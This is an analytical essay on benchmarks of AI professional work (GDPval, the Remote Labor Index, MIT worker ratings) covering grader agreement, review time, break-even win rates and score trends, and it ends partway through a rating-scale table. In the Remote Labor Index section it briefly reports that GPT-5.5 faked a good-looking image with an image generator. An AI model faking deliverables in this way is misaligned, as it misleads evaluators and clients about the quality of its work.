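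A grader who can't tell two deliverables apart may pick one at random or call a tie. If all graders guess, the model's win-or-tie rate is 50%, but if they all call ties, it is 100%. The same inability to tell the work apart can therefore look like parity or like a large win for the model, depending on how willing graders are to call ties. The *GDPval* poster plots wins plus ties against a parity line at 50%, which favours models with many ties.

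Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, charts clear wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. If graders called every comparison a tie, the model would score 0% on clear wins and 100% on wins plus ties. OpenAI also publishes a "no ties" score, which is 37.1% for GPT-5 and 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both figures are close to what you get by counting each tie as half a win, a method that scores equal quality at 50% however many ties there are.

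### A second look at GPT-5's losses

The researchers also had other experts from the same occupations review deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost to the human. These experts could rate GPT-5's work as catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud), bad (unfit for use but not dangerous), or acceptable but subpar (usable, although the human's was stronger). They could also disagree with the original grader and say that GPT-5's version was better.

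*GDPval* reports the results as approximate shares of the ratings, from which the shares for "bad" and "acceptable but subpar" follow by subtraction:

| Second expert's rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's version was better | 23% |
| Acceptable but subpar | 48% |
| Bad | 26% |
| Catastrophic | 3% |

About seven in ten ratings of GPT-5's losing work described it as usable or better than the human's. A win rate doesn't show this, because it counts a slightly duller slide deck and a dangerous care plan equally as losses.

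The 23% roughly matches the general level of agreement between graders, as the researchers note, so it does not show that the original graders were too hard on GPT-5 or that nearly a quarter of its losses should count as wins. At 70.8% agreement, two graders differ on about 29 comparisons in 100. In half of those, or about 15, the first grader prefers the human and the second prefers GPT-5. GPT-5 lost 61 comparisons in 100, so a second grader should reverse about 24% of its losses.

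In the other half of the disagreements, GPT-5 won the comparison but a second grader would have chosen the human's work. GPT-5 had only 39 wins and ties, so these 15 disagreements mean we should expect second graders to reverse about 38% of those results. The researchers describe re-grading only the losses. If they had re-graded everything, the reversals would have roughly balanced, and GPT-5's score would have stayed about the same.

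The second experts also had a different task from the original graders. Their options included disagreeing with the original grader, so they presumably knew that this grader had preferred the human's work. This may have made some of them reluctant to disagree, in which case 23% is too low.

The severity ratings are perhaps more useful than the reversals. If the re-graded losses were typical, a second expert would have judged about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables unfit for use, including nearly 2% that were catastrophic. These figures count only deliverables that lost. If the first grader missed a dangerous error in a polished report, that report could have beaten the human's version and never reached the second expert.

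## How long GDPval's graders took, and what that does to the savings

When it launched GDPval, OpenAI said that the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than professionals, but that these figures cover only the models' running time and price, not human oversight. Someone has to read a model's work before it goes to a client, and OpenAI's researchers recorded how long their graders spent doing that. *GDPval* uses these times in an appendix to recalculate the savings, and most of GPT-5's advantage disappears.

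### The measured times

On average, a professional takes 404 minutes to do one of GDPval's 220 public tasks, and a grader takes 109 minutes to review the result. At median wages for each occupation, the work costs $361 and the review costs $86.

GDPval's completion times and review times differ in reliability. The task writers reported how long the work takes, and reviewers from the same occupation checked and corrected their figures. Software tracked how long the graders spent on review.

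The 109 minutes cover only each expert's first grading of a task, while the paper's average of "over an hour" per comparison probably includes repeat gradings. Repeat gradings should lower the average, because an expert who already knows the request, the source files and the human's version has less to read. The first-time figure is more relevant to someone checking a single AI deliverable at work.

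### From 90 times faster to 1.12

The researchers imagine a professional who gives the task to the AI, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. They use the model's win rate as the chance that it is. The expected time is

time with one try = generation + review + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to generate a deliverable, and the professional takes 109 minutes to review it. GPT-5's win rate is 39%, so the professional redoes the other 61% of tasks, at 404 minutes each. The average time per task is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves 44 minutes out of 404, which makes the work 1.12 times faster. Without the review and the redoing, it would be 90 times faster.

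The professional could also keep asking the AI for new versions until one is good enough. At a 39% win rate this takes 2.6 tries on average, each costing 113.5 minutes to generate and review:

time with repeated tries = (generation + review) / win rate

That comes to 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster. *GDPval* gives these speeds for four OpenAI models, where a figure below 1 means that using the AI makes the work slower:

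| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The figure for repeated tries is the less reliable of the two. GDPval notes that it understates the AI's savings, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and review the next version faster. If every review after the first took an hour, GPT-5 would be about 1.9 times faster. But the formula also applies one average win rate to every task. If GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, its average would still be 39%, but it would need an average of ten tries for each of the harder tasks. The average time across all tasks would then be about 650 minutes, far longer than working by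 hand, although a sensible professional would give up on the AI for those harder tasks long before the tenth try.

### The break-even win rate

Each try with GPT-5 costs 113.5 minutes, and a successful one saves 404. The AI therefore saves time only if

win rate > 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

The same threshold applies to repeated tries. Measured by cost, it is about 24%, because review is a slightly smaller share of the cost than of the time.

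GPT-4o is well below the threshold. Generating and reviewing its work takes 110 minutes per task, but only one attempt in eight succeeds, so it saves about 50 minutes of work on average and the professional loses about an hour. Asking GPT-4o for new versions until one succeeds would take eight tries on average, or nearly 15 hours.

The break-even rate depends heavily on the self-reported task time of 404 minutes. If the tasks took 300 minutes, the rate would be 38%, and GPT-5 would barely reach it. If they took the nine and a half hours listed in another of the paper's tables, the rate would be 20%.

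The savings also depend on the length of the tasks that the AI wins. The published speedup of 1.12 is calculated as if a success saves 404 minutes on average, but models did best on short tasks. If the tasks GPT-5 wins take less than 291 minutes by hand on average, trying it once saves no time, because it wins 39% of the time and a try takes 113.5 minutes, which is 39% of 291.

Newer models are well above the threshold. GPT-5.2 Thinking has a 70.9% win-or-tie rate, and OpenAI says it worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals, which implies up to 37 minutes per task. With the same review time, trying the model once would make the work at least 1.5 times faster. OpenAI reports a rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Even if that model produced its work instantly, the work would be only about 2.4 times faster, and review would take almost two thirds of the time still needed.

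### Whether every loss needs redoing

The formula treats every deliverable that loses to the human's as worthless. But a manager wouldn't spend seven hours replacing a usable report because a colleague could have written a slightly better one. Someone who does start again has already read the request and the source files, so the work should take them less time.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore estimates that GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times faster if every losing deliverable needs a full redo and 3.56 times faster if none needs any fixing. No model could exceed a speedup of about 3.7 times under this procedure, because even a perfect, instant model would leave 109 minutes of review.

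The second experts' severity ratings imply that about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. If a professional redoes only those, the expected time falls to 185 minutes and the work is about 2.2 times faster. This estimate seems more realistic than the 1.12-times speedup, but it depends on the reviewer correctly identifying the 18%.

### If reviewers pass bad work

All of these calculations assume that reviewers never accept a bad deliverable. This is unlikely, given how often GDPval's graders disagreed. If reviewers accept all the good work but also pass a share f of the bad work, then

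defective share of accepted work = (1 − win rate) × f / [win rate + (1 − win rate) × f]

GPT-5's win rate is 39%. If reviewers also accept 20% of its bad deliverables (f = 20%), they accept 39 good ones and about 12 bad ones in every 100, so about 24% of the accepted work is defective.

Missing these defects also makes the AI look more useful, because the professional doesn't spend time redoing the bad work:

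| Bad work that reviewers pass | Defective share of accepted work | Apparent speed with one try |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.12× |
| 5% | 7% | 1.16× |
| 10% | 14% | 1.20× |
| 20% | 24% | 1.30× |
| 50% | 44% | 1.71× |
| 100% | 61% | 3.56× |

The formula counts a deliverable as defective if it is worse than the human's version, which is a harsh standard. If only the 18% of deliverables that second experts would call unfit count as defective, and one in five of those is accepted, about 4% of the accepted work is defective. That is much better, though it may still be too high for care plans or tax filings.

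Missed defects take time to fix later. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of office workflows, includes the work of correcting errors that get past review, and concludes that average time savings can overstate what an organisation gains. Lijo proposes dividing the time saved by the number of extra defects, which gives the correction time per defect at which the AI stops being worthwhile. In the 20% row, the professional saves 93 minutes and lets through 0.122 defects per task. Assuming the professional's own work would have had no defects, the AI saves time overall only if a missed defect takes less than about 13 hours to fix.

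Lijo applies the same method to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% got it right. A third group, which had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes.

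### What the times leave out

GDPval's graders could compare the AI's deliverable with a human's, but someone who uses AI to avoid doing the task would have only the AI's. The human version may have made review faster, since a section missing from the AI's report is easier to spot when the other report has it. But graders also had to read a second deliverable and justify their choice. We can't tell whether checking the AI's work alone would take more or less than 109 minutes.

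The researchers also leave out the review of human work, though they say it would commonly happen for these tasks. If a colleague spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work a professional made by hand, that work would take 513 minutes in all. Trying GPT-5 once first would reduce this to about 426 minutes, so the speedup would rise only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.20, and the break-even win rate would fall to 22%.

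A catastrophic error could wipe out the savings from many tasks. Nearly 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in five of these, about one task in 270 would put a catastrophic error into use. At the same miss rate, the professional saves about $98 per task, so the savings would disappear if these errors cost more than about $27,000 each on average, even if every other missed defect cost nothing. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that. Reviewers may well catch dangerous errors more often than ordinary ones, which would raise the threshold.

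### Checking and rework in real jobs

Surveys suggest that checking and rework use up a large part of the time AI saves, but less than in the researchers' one-try calculation. *The Secret Overhead of the AI Boom* reports a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the US, the UK and Australia, who said AI saved them an average of 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours, or about 55% of the savings, checking and correcting its output and rewriting prompts. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts the share at 37%.

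The equivalent for GPT-5 on GDPval is 27% if nothing needs redoing and 89% if every task the AI loses has to be redone. Both surveys' figures fall between these limits, so they are roughly consistent with GDPval. Workers would probably lose less than 89%, because they can choose which tasks to give the AI, while GDPval's calculation includes tasks the AI does badly. They may also check the AI's work less carefully than paid graders do.

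Such surveys are weak evidence, however, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The research organisation METR tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real issues in software projects they knew well, and each issue was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

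The GDPval formula predicts a slowdown of this kind for a model below the break-even rate. Most of the issues were also much shorter than GDPval's tasks, so the same amount of checking would use up a larger share of the possible savings. Lijo re-analysed METR's data and found that developers spent 14.9 minutes per issue on fixes after a colleague's review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. The 19% slowdown is also uncertain, because METR's study had only 16 developers.

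The result may not hold for newer tools. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, nine returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, according to Lijo. But *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the experiment had become unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. If those who refused were the ones AI helped most, the true saving was larger than 18%.

Hospitals have logged the time more directly. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 emergency departments where clinicians could have an AI draft notes from their conversations with patients. The time the same clinicians spent finishing AI drafts and finishing their own differed by a median of only 0.17 minutes. Timing started after the first draft in both cases, so the comparison leaves out any time the AI saved in writing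 that draft. Clinicians also chose when to use the AI, and may have used it for different kinds of patients.

Correcting an AI draft can be faster than writing from scratch. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, four physicians took 54 seconds on average to correct AI-written summaries of eye-clinic visits. The researchers estimated that typing the human-written versions would take 110 seconds. By that estimate, the work was about twice as fast with AI, close to the 2.2-fold speedup for GPT-5 when professionals redo only unfit work. But the AI's summaries were shorter than the human ones, and the 110-second estimate included only typing time, not time spent thinking.

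A wider analysis, *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, pooled 17 studies that counted clinicians' editing time and found that AI still reduced documentation time overall. Results varied widely between studies, and a statistical test suggested that less favourable ones may have gone unpublished. Clinical notes are also much shorter than most GDPval deliverables, and clinicians have just seen the patient, so they can recognise errors more easily than someone checking a long report on unfamiliar source files.

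People may also check AI output more or less carefully as they get used to the tools. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code, but respondents on average reported no such reduction in the time they spent reviewing it. One developer recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, with "a lot more fact checking", while another was spending more time checking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. The first developer will record the larger time saving, whether or not the code contains more errors.

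## The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

GDPval's graders choose between two deliverables, so a model can lose with a usable report. In the Remote Labor Index, graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept a freelance project that an AI agent has carried out from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the index in October 2025, a month after GDPval. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons in GDPval, but graders accepted only 1.7% of its projects in the Remote Labor Index.

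### Projects bought from freelancers

Most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. They posted jobs on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed 89 earlier jobs on average. The researchers collected 550 projects from them, at an average price of $41, and rejected many in several rounds of checks. The final set has 240 projects, of which 207 came from the freelancers. Most of the others were examples the researchers found online and used with the makers' permission.

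Each project has a brief, input files and the human professional's deliverable. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone replacing the emerald-cut one, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Another wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a third wants a browser game in which players merge falling objects.

The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project. The median was 11.5 hours, but a few very long projects, one of them 450 hours, raised the average. Prices were also skewed, with a mean of $633 and a median of $200. The researchers looked at 275 completed jobs from a random sample of Upwork freelancers and found similar lengths.

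The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. The researchers excluded work that involves physical labour, a team or contact with the client, such as photography, project management and tutoring. They left out search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and desktop software because graders couldn't view it in a web browser. They also excluded most legal work for privacy reasons.

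The Remote Labor Index also excluded content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have provided little information. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score, so the best agent's 2.5% in 2025 is not an estimate of how much Upwork work AI could do. The other exclusions may raise the score, since work that depends on talking to a client is probably hard for an agent that gets one brief and is told not to ask questions.

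### The three verdicts

A grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and the human deliverable, and then examines the AI's version. There is no blinding. The grader knows which version came from the AI, and the training materials list typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images or a building that changes shape between views. The grader then gives one of three verdicts, with a written justification:

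1. The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the human's or is much lower in quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for the second verdict and is also better overall than the human's.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict.

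The scale has no obvious place for work that is somewhat worse than the human's but that a client would still accept. The first verdict doesn't fit because the client would accept the work, and the second doesn't fit because the work is worse. This could matter a great deal, because "acceptable but subpar" was the most common rating when experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work in GDPval. Two careful graders in the Remote Labor Index could give such work opposite verdicts while agreeing about its quality.

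Mazeika and colleagues told graders to imagine a reasonable client rather than rely on their own tastes, and to allow for flaws in the human version. If the freelancer's floor plan had a minor flaw or lacked something that wasn't critical, graders were not to penalise the AI's plan for a similar flaw or omission. This is fair, since in most cases a real client had paid for the human version. But work can meet the reasonable-client standard on delivery and still be defective, because clients often hire freelancers for skills they lack themselves. They may accept a plan with a wrong measurement and find out only when the builder arrives.

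Three graders judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. (An appendix describes two graders, with a third to break ties, which gives the same result for a pass or a fail.)

### Why the researchers dropped rubrics

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that AI work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where quality is hard to specify in advance. They switched to a holistic judgment, which they compare to how experts review papers and grant applications.

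A rubric for the engagement ring might include the marquise cut, the two colours of gold and a working 3D model, but it would catch a flaw in the prongs that hold the stone only if someone had thought of the prongs beforehand. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July 2026 update to the index, describes such a flaw in a ring produced by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The ring looks much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs have a crude, rounded design, and the Center considers the ring unprofessional.

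The researchers also liked holistic grading because it is fast: a trained grader can go straight to a major problem without working through a long list. This works well for rejecting work, since one serious flaw is enough. But to accept work, a grader has to be satisfied that nothing important is wrong anywhere, and a checklist helps people look everywhere. The case against rubrics was therefore strongest in 2025, when nearly everything failed. A compromise would be to keep the overall verdict but have graders complete a short checklist before they pass anything.

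### Who the graders were

Mazeika and colleagues describe the graders as "trained workers and subject experts". Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, calls them trained experts. Neither description includes a minimum number of years in an occupation, which GDPval required, or a requirement that graders work in the field they judge, such as architects for floor plans and jewellers for rings.

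Using trained generalists as graders probably made no difference for many of the 2025 failures. Anyone can see that a video lasts 8 seconds when the client asked for 8 minutes. A trained generalist may also be a fair stand-in for a client, who is often not a professional either. But a generalist is less likely than a professional to notice that a bathroom plan puts the toilet where a plumber can't connect it. The researchers suggest using more experienced graders if agreement falls as the AI's work improves.

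### Eleven minutes for a project of 29 hours

Graders in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. That is about 0.7% of the 28.9 hours a professional took to complete an average project. Two or three graders judged each deliverable, for a combined 23 to 34 minutes. In GDPval, a first review alone took 109 minutes, or 27% of the time needed to do the task.

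The comparison is a little unfair because Mazeika and colleagues told graders to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Nearly everything failed, so the 11.4 minutes mostly reflect how long it took to find such a flaw. Passing a deliverable presumably took longer.

Most of the faults the graders recorded are easy to spot. In roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to another. These shares overlap because a deliverable can have several faults. The true shares may be higher, because a grader who stops at a corrupted file doesn't see the faults in the rest.

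Some projects are too large to check properly in 20 minutes. One client's brief calls for more than 30 files, covering three designs for a bathroom, six furniture layouts for an apartment, and plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet. A grader who spent all 20 minutes on only the AI's files would have about 35 seconds for each, enough to notice that a file is missing or that the bathroom changes from one image to the next. But the client supplied a floor plan in metres and wants the layouts in feet and inches, and checking every conversion would take much longer.

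Graders also viewed the files in a web browser, on a platform that displays dozens of formats. This makes it practical to judge such varied work, but viewing a 3D model or a layered design in a browser doesn't show well whether the client could edit the file in professional software. The Center for AI Safety itself argues in its July 2026 update that a proper evaluation requires opening the files in the right professional applications.

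A short review can therefore support a fail much better than a pass.

### What 94.4% agreement is worth

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed on 94.4% of verdicts using the final version of the instructions. They had revised the instructions and checked the graders' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects.

Revising instructions this way is normal, and it can make graders better by clearing up confusion. But it can also raise agreement by steering them all towards the same easily spotted faults. If all graders learn to fail any image with garbled text, they will agree more often without getting better at judging layouts where the text is fine.

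The larger problem is that nearly everything failed, which makes agreement by luck very common. The researchers do not report what share of the votes were passes. If it was 4%, agreement by luck would be 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%, so

kappa = (0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.27

The result is very sensitive to the assumed share of passes:

| Votes that were passes | Agreement by luck | Kappa | Chance that a second grader confirms a pass |
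|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 6% | 88.7% | 0.50 | 53% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

We can narrow down kappa using the published scores, which average about 1.75% for the six agents. Suppose three graders voted on every deliverable, 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of graders, and the researchers later overturned few of the passes. When three graders split, two of the three pairs disagree, so 5.6% disagreement between pairs means that 8.4% of deliverables had a split vote. Between 3.4% and 4.6% of all votes would then be passes, and kappa would be roughly 0.15 to 0.35. GDPval's graders agreed only 70.8% of the time but had a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4.

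On the same assumptions, a randomly chosen grader would have accepted about 4% of the agents' work, more than twice the share that passed by majority vote. For 7 or 8 of every 100 deliverables, one grader accepted the work but the other two rejected it. A real client is usually one person, so the chance that a client would have accepted the work in 2025 may have been closer to 4% than to 2%. By either figure, agents failed at nearly all of this work.

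### Comparing agents that all fail

Every agent scored below 3%, so the automation rate barely separates them. Manus, the best agent in 2025, passed six projects and GPT-5 passed four. The researchers therefore had graders compare two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the human's version for reference. Graders judged which was closer to being acceptable and which was better overall, and could call a tie on either question. The researchers converted these judgments into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in the leader's favor. They fixed the human score at 1,000. Manus got 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last place, got 411.

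Two graders gave the same verdict, out of three possible, 56.9% of the time. If each verdict were equally common, they would agree 33% of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.36. That is at least as high as the likely kappa for the 94.4% agreement, even though the raw agreement is much lower.

One grader preferred the first agent and another preferred the second only 5.9% of the time. Most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance would produce opposite preferences 22% of the time, so graders shared some sense of which work was better. The evidence would be weaker if ties were very common. If 60% of verdicts were ties and the rest were split evenly, chance would produce opposite preferences only 8% of the time.

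### Rechecking the verdicts

Mazeika and colleagues also re-examined every deliverable that graders had passed, to catch false acceptances. This was manageable because so few had passed; the six agents' final scores add up to only 25 passes.

To look for false rejections, two of the authors graded a randomly chosen agent's work on each of 50 random projects. They found no case in which graders had wrongly failed the AI. That doesn't mean the rate was zero. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample of 50 is the r for which

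(1 − r)^50 = 0.05

which gives 5.8%. The researchers report this limit themselves. It is more than twice the top score of 2.5%, so the audit can't rule out that graders wrongly rejected more good work than they accepted. If the limit applied to Manus, its true score could have been about 8%. A clean sample of about 120 projects would have brought the limit below 2.5%.

The two checks are also uneven, because rechecking every pass can only lower the score, while the check on 50 projects was too small to raise it much. Both relied on the researchers' own judgment. A researcher who knows that agents nearly always fail may be quick to agree with a fail, and may miss the same wrong measurement in a floor plan that the graders missed. Having architects and animators recheck a sample of passes and fails, without knowing the original verdicts, would be more convincing.

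### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

The top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026 and to 41.3% by November. The last column below converts the percentages into projects out of 240:

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
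| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some July reports give Fable 5 a slightly different score, such as the 16.1% in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders had evaluated only 218 of the index's 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240.

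The published scores seem to include the 10 projects that Mazeika and colleagues released as examples, even though they kept the other 230 private for scoring. A score of 8.33%, for example, matches 20 projects out of 240 but no whole number out of 230. Developers could have practised on the 10 public projects, but even if Fable 5 had passed all 10 for that reason, it would still have passed 28 others.

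The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of such work, Manus's six passes are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, and Fable 5's 38 passes with a rate of about 12% to 21%. The improvement from Manus to Fable 5 is much too large to be luck, but the one-project difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 could be.

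Part of the rise up to July came from a better setup. In 2025 the researchers limited spending to $30 per project, and their computer-use agent had a default session limit of one hour. For the July models, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, on a computer with over 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, so that the first agent could revise it. The Center found this especially useful. It didn't report running the 2025 models under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the models themselves. The distinction may not matter to an employer, who would also use the best available setup.

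The newest scores date from the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, the subject of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes all three November scores from Anthropic's published comparison and warns that 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI could remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the model's gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important, and says the model can now handle tasks that were previously impossible. He also notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval, so Anthropic's models rank differently on the two kinds of test.

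### Agreement and grading time since 2025

Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to agree less and take longer as the AI's work improved, because glaring errors would become rarer. The Center for AI Safety's July update has no new figure for agreement or grading time. Scale Labs still quoted the 94.4% agreement rate beside the July scores, though that rate was measured on the work of agents that failed at almost everything.

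Percent agreement could fall by almost 30 points from 2025 without the graders becoming less consistent, because they would agree less often by chance. If about 16% of votes are passes, as Fable 5's score suggests, chance alone would produce 73% agreement. At 41%, the rate suggested by Fable 5.2's score, it would produce 52%. If kappa stayed at 0.27, the graders would agree on about 81% of Fable 5's deliverables and 65% of Fable 5.2's. If they still agreed 94.4% of the time on Fable 5, kappa would be about 0.79, and they would be much more consistent than they appeared to be in 2025.

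Grading time matters more than it did, too. In 2025, almost every verdict was a fail, for which 11 minutes may well be enough. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 passes, about four times as many as the six agents of 2025 had together. Each of those passes requires a grader to conclude that a whole project has no serious fault, and rechecking them all is a much bigger job than it was. (The Center tried an automated grader in July, but it was far too generous, and GPT-5.5 had faked one good-looking image with an image generator.)

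### Why GDPval gave such a different picture

Readers in the autumn of 2025 could find evidence that AI was close to matching professionals and evidence that it could do almost none of their work. The difference was not that one group had tested better models. GPT-5 took both tests:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's score | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
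| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, drawings, audio |
| Graders | At least four years in the occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Did graders know which version was the AI's? | Not officially | Yes |
| Average grading time | 109 minutes for a first review | 11.4 minutes |

The gap also persisted. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in GDPval and 6.3% in the Remote Labor Index, despite the better working conditions of July 2026.

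The type of work is probably the main reason. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks concentrate on software, research and writing, where models already do well, while much freelance work involves design, video and other media. Their results fit this. The few successes in 2025 included report writing and interactive data charts, along with images and audio. Agents did badly when they had to check and correct something visual or interactive, such as a building or a game. Many of the failures, such as empty files and truncated videos, would also have lost in GDPval, whoever graded them.

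Project length seems to matter less than a comparison with GDPval suggests. The projects took professionals about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and GDPval's win rates fell as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates in the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly with the time a professional needed. In minutes, models finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

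The shorter grading time is not a good explanation either. A hurried grader is more likely to miss a hidden error than to imagine one, so more time would probably have lowered the 2025 scores, if anything. Knowing which version came from the AI could have lowered the scores, especially among graders trained to look for AI faults. But this bias can hardly explain a difference of 37 percentage points when so many deliverables were incomplete or broken. It could matter more now that many verdicts are likely to be closer. An evaluator could measure it by including a second freelancer's work and telling graders it might be from an AI, which would also provide a human benchmark for Fable 5.2's 41.3%.

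Mazeika and colleagues interpret the contrast differently. In their view, GDPval indicates how far AI can help people with their work, while their own index measures whether it can do entire projects alone. The designs don't support such a sharp distinction, because both give a model a written request and some files and require it to return finished work without help. A company that buys market reports would learn more from GDPval's scores, and one that buys animated advertisements would learn more from the Remote Labor Index, even if both wanted to automate the whole job.

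## Rating AI work with no human version beside it: MIT's worker ratings and UpBench

Graders in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index could compare the AI's work with a human professional's, but this makes evaluation expensive because a professional has to do every task first. Two other evaluations didn't use a human version. In a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, workers rated AI answers by whether a manager would accept them. In UpBench, from the freelance marketplace Upwork, freelancers checked AI work against lists of requirements.

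### Thousands of tasks from a government database

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied whether AI improves in sudden jumps on particular kinds of work or gradually across all of it. From O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and tasks, they used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a text-only AI could save a worker more than 10% of the time, which left 11,768 out of 18,786. They then used GPT-5 to write six specific prompts of about 150 words for each task, and to check that every prompt contained the necessary information, needed only a text response and represented a meaningful part of the task. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 prompts.

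One prompt gives a waiter a task of about five minutes. The restaurant's till has broken down, and the waiter must write three bills for a table of five, with a half-price plate of calamari split between two of them. Another prompt gives a training specialist a week-long task, designing a nine-month leadership programme for factory staff on a budget of $150,000.

The study covers far more occupations than GDPval's 44, but turning every task into text changes some of the work. For example, O\*NET lists helping students outside class as a task. GPT-5's prompt calls for an outline of how a tutor would spend 30 minutes with one student, so the AI plans a session but doesn't teach it. Similarly, the ratings for repair work cover only what workers could write down. This probably helps to explain why installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate of any job family, at 69.0%, while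 legal work has the lowest, at 49.8%.

### Five answers and a nine-point scale

The researchers used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, from very small ones to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Five models answered each prompt in at most 700 words. One worker then read all five answers and rated each as a hypothetical manager would. The Mertens and colleagues paper's first version gives the wording of all nine points, which comes to this:

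| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful: needs complete, extensive or substantial rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after major, moderate or minor edits |
| 7 | Usable without edits and minimally sufficient |
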